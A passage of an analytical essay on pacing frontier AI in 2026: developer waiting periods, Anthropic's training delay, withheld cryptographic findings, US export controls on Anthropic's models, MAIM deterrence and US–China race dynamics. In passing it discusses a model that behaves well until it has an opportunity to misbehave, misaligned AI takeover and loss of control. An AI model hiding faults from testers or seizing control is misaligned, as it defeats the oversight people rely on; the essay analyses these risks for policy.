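| What happens during the wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
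|---|---|---|---|
| Research stops | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |
| Research runs at half the speed the new model would allow (*f* = 2) | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| The new model would have been only 20 percent faster (*f* = 1.2) | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

In September, Amodei asked for an extra year or two. Anthropic's wait falls far short of that on any assumption. The waits he wants required by law would provide a year only if research almost stopped during each one. They would have to be much longer to provide the time he asked for, which may be why he wants an agency to be able to extend them.

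A wait also gives people time to test a model before it helps build its successor. If they find a hidden fault on the tenth day, Anthropic can keep the model away from that work. Two weeks is long enough to find faults that show up quickly, but not to catch a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

### Anthropic's training delay

Häggström does not include in his sum Anthropic's larger concession, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next models. The delay is as long as three of the waiting periods combined, and it stops a major piece of work entirely. Security is one reason for it, and according to Constantin the company has already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

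Amodei called six weeks substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic therefore risks more against OpenAI and Google than against China. It will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to start training.

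Even a longer delay would not satisfy Häggström. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to postpone doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 20 percent chance, independently of each other. If both build AI, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 28 percent. If the careful one stops, the risk falls to 20 percent. Staying in the race therefore makes the world safer only if the careful developer lowers its rival's risk to below about 11 percent, either by setting an example or by building AI that helps defend against the rival's.

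Amodei's "race to the top" would have to achieve something on that scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the bargain is worthwhile, because Anthropic's progress also pushes others to race to superintelligence. He notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place. If so, the reasons for staying in the race only weakly support leading it, and Anthropic could slow down more than it has and still set an example.

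### The withheld cryptographic findings

Anthropic and OpenAI took their clearest joint step on December 5. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government before the announcement. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

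Either company could have exposed the weakness of widely used software by publishing, so each one's silence is useful only if the other is silent too. But this agreement was easy to reach. Publishing would have brought some prestige and a great deal of blame, and neither company lost a customer or a day of training by keeping quiet. A slowdown is much harder to agree on because a company that breaks the agreement can gain a lead.

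The weaknesses also can't stay secret for very long, because if two companies found them independently, a third probably can. If downloadable models trail by their usual lag in cybersecurity, anyone could make similar discoveries around the middle of 2027, or somewhat later if the unreleased models are well ahead of the released ones. Both companies plan to switch to newer cryptographic standards in the first half of that year.

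### Who is bound to whom

Apart from the cryptographic findings, these measures are unilateral in practice, even those that several companies signed together. Under the White House accord, Google has no claim against Meta if Meta misses a deadline. OpenAI's contracts are with its assessors, and Anthropic can end its waiting period whenever it likes. So none of these measures changes what a company gains by racing while its rivals are careful. They might still build some trust, and Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators suggests that one company's move can prompt another's. But OpenAI's agreements two months later were narrower than that promise, and other companies' promises may be narrowed in the same way.

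No developer has adopted the measures that would depend on rivals. Anthropic won't wait 60 to 90 days unless its competitors do the same, and the companies have not set the limits on progress in Amodei's second step. Anthropic's older safety policy does contain promises that depend on competitors' conduct, but Anthropic set those conditions itself, and no rival has agreed to them.

Karpf's objection that AI companies have no legal duty like the one banks have applies to all of these commitments. OpenAI chooses what its assessors may see, Anthropic chooses how long to wait, and each signatory of the accord hires its own auditor. The employees who signed the July statement seem to have recognized this problem, since they took their request to a government.

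The measures concern how carefully companies build AGI. They don't give rivals or the public access to it, a share of the profits, ownership or votes. The nearest things to sharing AGI are OpenAI's old offer to assist a rival that is close to building it and the stake held by Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, but neither came from an agreement between competitors.

Some of the precautions temporarily reduce sharing. During Anthropic's pause on general releases, its rivals and customers can't use any new frontier model it has trained. The pause may well be the right decision for safety, but it also makes a secret lead harder to notice. Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about the models that would reveal such a lead.

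## Would governments and rival states leave the choice to developers?

Developers decide how to pace and share their AI only as long as governments let them. In June 2026 an American government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. A foreign government that expected to be dominated by an American AGI couldn't give the developer orders, but it could try to steal the system, sabotage it or bomb the data centre.

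### What Washington did in 2026

A government can take over an AI project, restrict it, or direct who gets to use it. The United States hasn't taken over a frontier developer, although in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In 2026 the US government used the two milder options.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using secret tests of their hacking ability. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

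Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. It complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. The method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do.

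The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the order stretches export law. In May 2025 the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for model weights.

Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which is different from doing what its developer intends. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, but said this should not become the long-term default.

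Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of Claude. The request to OpenAI counts against this, since the administration had no such feud with OpenAI.

Think tanks on the left and the right see a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order created one from the start, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the framework voluntary "in name only". Licences normally have published conditions, but the administration finalised the framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued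 for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The feud over military uses began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers unsafe to rely on. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November,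 according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is a problem for any developer hoping to limit government use of its AGI, because the government can treat the limits themselves as a security risk.

The export controls matter more to customers abroad. Even if a developer offers its AI to the whole world, these customers now know that the US government can cut them off in an evening. That gives them more reason to want a model they can download, and the best of those are Chinese. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warns that the American restrictions could help Chinese rivals win foreign sales.

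### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States that can't regulate a foreign AI project might threaten it instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that such threats could prevent a race. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning goes like this:

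1. A state sees a rival trying to build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it may dominate everyone, and if it loses control of the AI, everyone may suffer. Either outcome threatens the state's survival.
2. The state can derail the project. It would start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres only as a last resort.
3. The rival expects this, so it sees that a bid for superintelligence would probably fail and might start a war.
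4. Every major power is in the same position, so none of them makes the attempt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal deserves study, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's victory seemed close, but they doubt it would be stable.

One problem is detecting a rival's bid for superintelligence. States can count missiles, but they can't photograph better algorithms, which also reduce the need for huge data centres over time. Mistakes would be common even with good spies. Suppose one suspicious data centre in 20 houses a bid for superintelligence, and spies flag 90 percent of those sites and 10 percent of the innocent ones. Only 32 percent of the flagged sites would then house such a bid.

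The threshold for attacking is also unclear. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but AI improves gradually, and no single improvement obviously justifies an attack. Both governments would need to believe that AI beyond some point is either extremely dangerous or decisive, and each would need to know that the other believes it. A leader who regards superintelligence as science fiction won't take the threat seriously and may carry on building.

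Escalation is the most serious objection. MAIM looks fairly safe if covert sabotage works, but developers may use AI to fix their software and guard their buildings until sabotage no longer works. Suppose that a state rates the harm from being dominated at 100, from retaliation for a cyberattack at 5, and from retaliation for a missile strike at 40. If either kind of attack would certainly succeed, a cyberattack is worthwhile when the chance that the flagged site is real exceeds 5 percent, and a missile strike when it exceeds 40 percent. At 32 percent, the state would hack the site but not bomb it. If better defences rule out hacking, the state does nothing until it puts the chance above 40 percent, and a missile strike is then its only option.

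Deterrence might also give a government a reason to train its AI to seek power, if it relies on that AI to hold off a powerful enemy. But delaying superintelligence by a few years would give researchers more time to work on alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or an open race carries the higher risk of nuclear war, and they expect MAIM could only postpone superintelligence.

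Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and tend to dismiss it, an attack might not destroy the programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. This last point has become more pressing now that METR and Anthropic publish estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.

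### Conflict before AGI exists

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) compares developers to passengers who crash a car by fighting over the steering wheel. If states attack each other because they think a rival is close to AGI, the disaster will happen before anyone has an AGI to align.

In Young's model, companies and states repeatedly choose how much of their computing power to devote to AGI and whether to share what they learn. Each player gains from its own capability and from shared knowledge, but loses as its rivals become more capable. New players occasionally join. Inspectors who audit a cheating player catch it 80 percent of the time.

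By the main theorem, everyone can keep cooperating and sharing if shared knowledge grows quickly enough, inspections are affordable, and punishment is harsh enough. Let *C* be what a player earns by cooperating, *D* what it earns by cheating, *P* the harm from punishment, and δ the value it puts on a payoff next period, as a fraction of the same payoff now. The condition on knowledge implies that *C* is greater than *P*, and the condition on punishment requires *P* to be at least *D*/δ, so *C* is greater than *D*/δ and therefore greater than *D*. If cheating earns 5 and δ is 0.9, for example, cooperating must earn more than about 5.6.

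So the theorem covers only cases in which cheating already brings no advantage, and doesn't show that cooperation could survive the temptation to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma. The sketched proof also borrows a result for games in which everyone sees every violation, although Young's inspectors miss one in five. The warning about early conflict may well be right, but it rests on a comparison with the nuclear arms race, because the equations don't include war.

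Young's practical proposals are more useful. Before each large training run, members of a consortium would register their plan in a cryptographic form that they couldn't alter later. They would also pool their model weights, and a member would lose access within 72 hours of a verified violation of the rules. That would be quick enough to deter cheating even when a race might end within months. However, a member could copy the pooled weights before cheating, and would then have much less to lose.

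### Does a democracy have to win first?

Many people in American AI companies and politics think a race between states is worth winning whatever the risks. Amodei gives a careful version of this argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines 100 million AI geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million assigned to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. If a country with such an AI fought one that was three years behind, it might be like Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He also argues that AI could make repression permanent, so he thinks it vital that the most powerful countries are democracies.

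Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. He wants this access to make membership so attractive that more and more countries accept the coalition's standards, until ideally the whole world has joined. Countries that refuse to cooperate would not get access.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a three-part reply to the case for racing, which they say depends on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters enormously who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

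**Racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit.** A misaligned AI could take over, but people could also misuse an aligned one, a frightened rival could start a war, rapid disruptions could add up to a collapse, and competition could push people to gradually hand over power to machines. Solving alignment addresses only the takeover. The other dangers call for laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build. Racing also shortens the time for alignment research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. This weakens the supporters' argument that slowing down would slow safety too because alignment research needs advanced models to study.

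**A small lead in AI may not bring dominance.** The winner might need to be many generations ahead, and rivals can prevent a gap that wide by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. Self-improving AI might widen the gap, but it also makes it more likely that no government controls the result. In Amodei's example, the marines have a three-year lead, at least three times what American companies usually have over Chinese ones.

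**There are workable alternatives.** States could agree on safety rules, check compliance and punish violations with sanctions, or deter one another along the lines of MAIM. The Cold War showed that bitter rivals can cooperate on arms control. But few people have proposed penalties strong enough to outweigh a prize as large as AGI, a weakness in this part of the argument that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly concede.

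Their payoffs for one state show how the argument changes the game:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race, as supporters of racing see it** | 4 | 2 |
| **Race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it** | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet even on their numbers, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their conclusion depends on a separate claim that racing makes a rival state more likely to race.

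Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that China would race if the United States did, and a 30 percent chance if it didn't. Holding back is then worth 2.1 to the United States. Racing is worth 1.4 with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, but 2.4 with the payoffs that supporters of racing assume. A supporter could therefore accept that the United States influences China's choice and still want to race, unless they also accepted that a race is more dangerous or less rewarding than they had assumed.

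Outsiders cannot easily tell whether China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues, who see little sign of it, suggest that American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race partly to avoid regulation. They also point out that Washington has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which would be odd in a race. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited the free movement of researchers between countries as further evidence that no race had begun. However, an order that bars a company's foreign employees from its best models is evidence of a race.

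### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI. Supporters of racing usually think about the first danger. Suppose a country has a 60 percent chance of finishing first, a 10 percent chance of war, and a 20 percent chance of losing control, and that these are independent. Its chance of finishing first, at peace and in control is only about 43 percent.

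War could start without anyone planning it. AI speeds up military decisions, which may tempt governments to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, two countries might each believe they would win. They might also fear that AI could find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving them unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent even a superintelligence from finding them. But a government that feared losing its missiles might still fire them early in a crisis.

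The paper offers less on how to avoid a race. International control of AI would face many of the obstacles that defeated plans for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. The most practical suggestion is to share safety methods freely. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI, so similar sharing would make sense now, at least for methods that don't also make AI more capable.

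### What an American pact could do without China

A pact among American companies would end the race between them, which is the closest one. The time it could gain depends on their lead over China. If Chinese developers kept advancing at the members' normal speed without needing to copy them, the members could delay any given level of AI by no more than that lead without falling behind.

Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than a year, so an American pact alone probably couldn't provide the extra year or two that he asked for in September. It could still allow longer testing and better security at the most dangerous moments.

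Chip controls could extend that time. If they held Chinese developers to 80 percent of the Americans' normal speed, the Americans could slow to that speed indefinitely without losing their lead. But China might see a pause backed by chip controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, and be less willing to join. The companies and the government would need to make clear what China would gain by slowing down too, such as access to chips or to the AI itself.

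The American government could help by turning the pact into law, which would bind companies that hadn't signed and remove most of the antitrust risk. The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that the government can stop a release. Amodei and Anthropic want it to have that power, under a public process with technical standards.

### Progress towards an international agreement

No agreement yet commits the United States and China to slow down or to inspect each other's AI projects. Neither country signed the Paris Call in November 2026, and the White House accord covers only American companies. Later that month, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on December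 31, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

A year is very little time for a treaty with inspections, and leading governments haven't agreed on what inspectors would look for. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting smaller by bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety. Joint safety research might succeed even if talks about limits failed, and it would give each side some idea of how the other judges the danger.

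Inspectors would eventually need to see the models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the unpublished American framework lets developers share their models with foreign governments.
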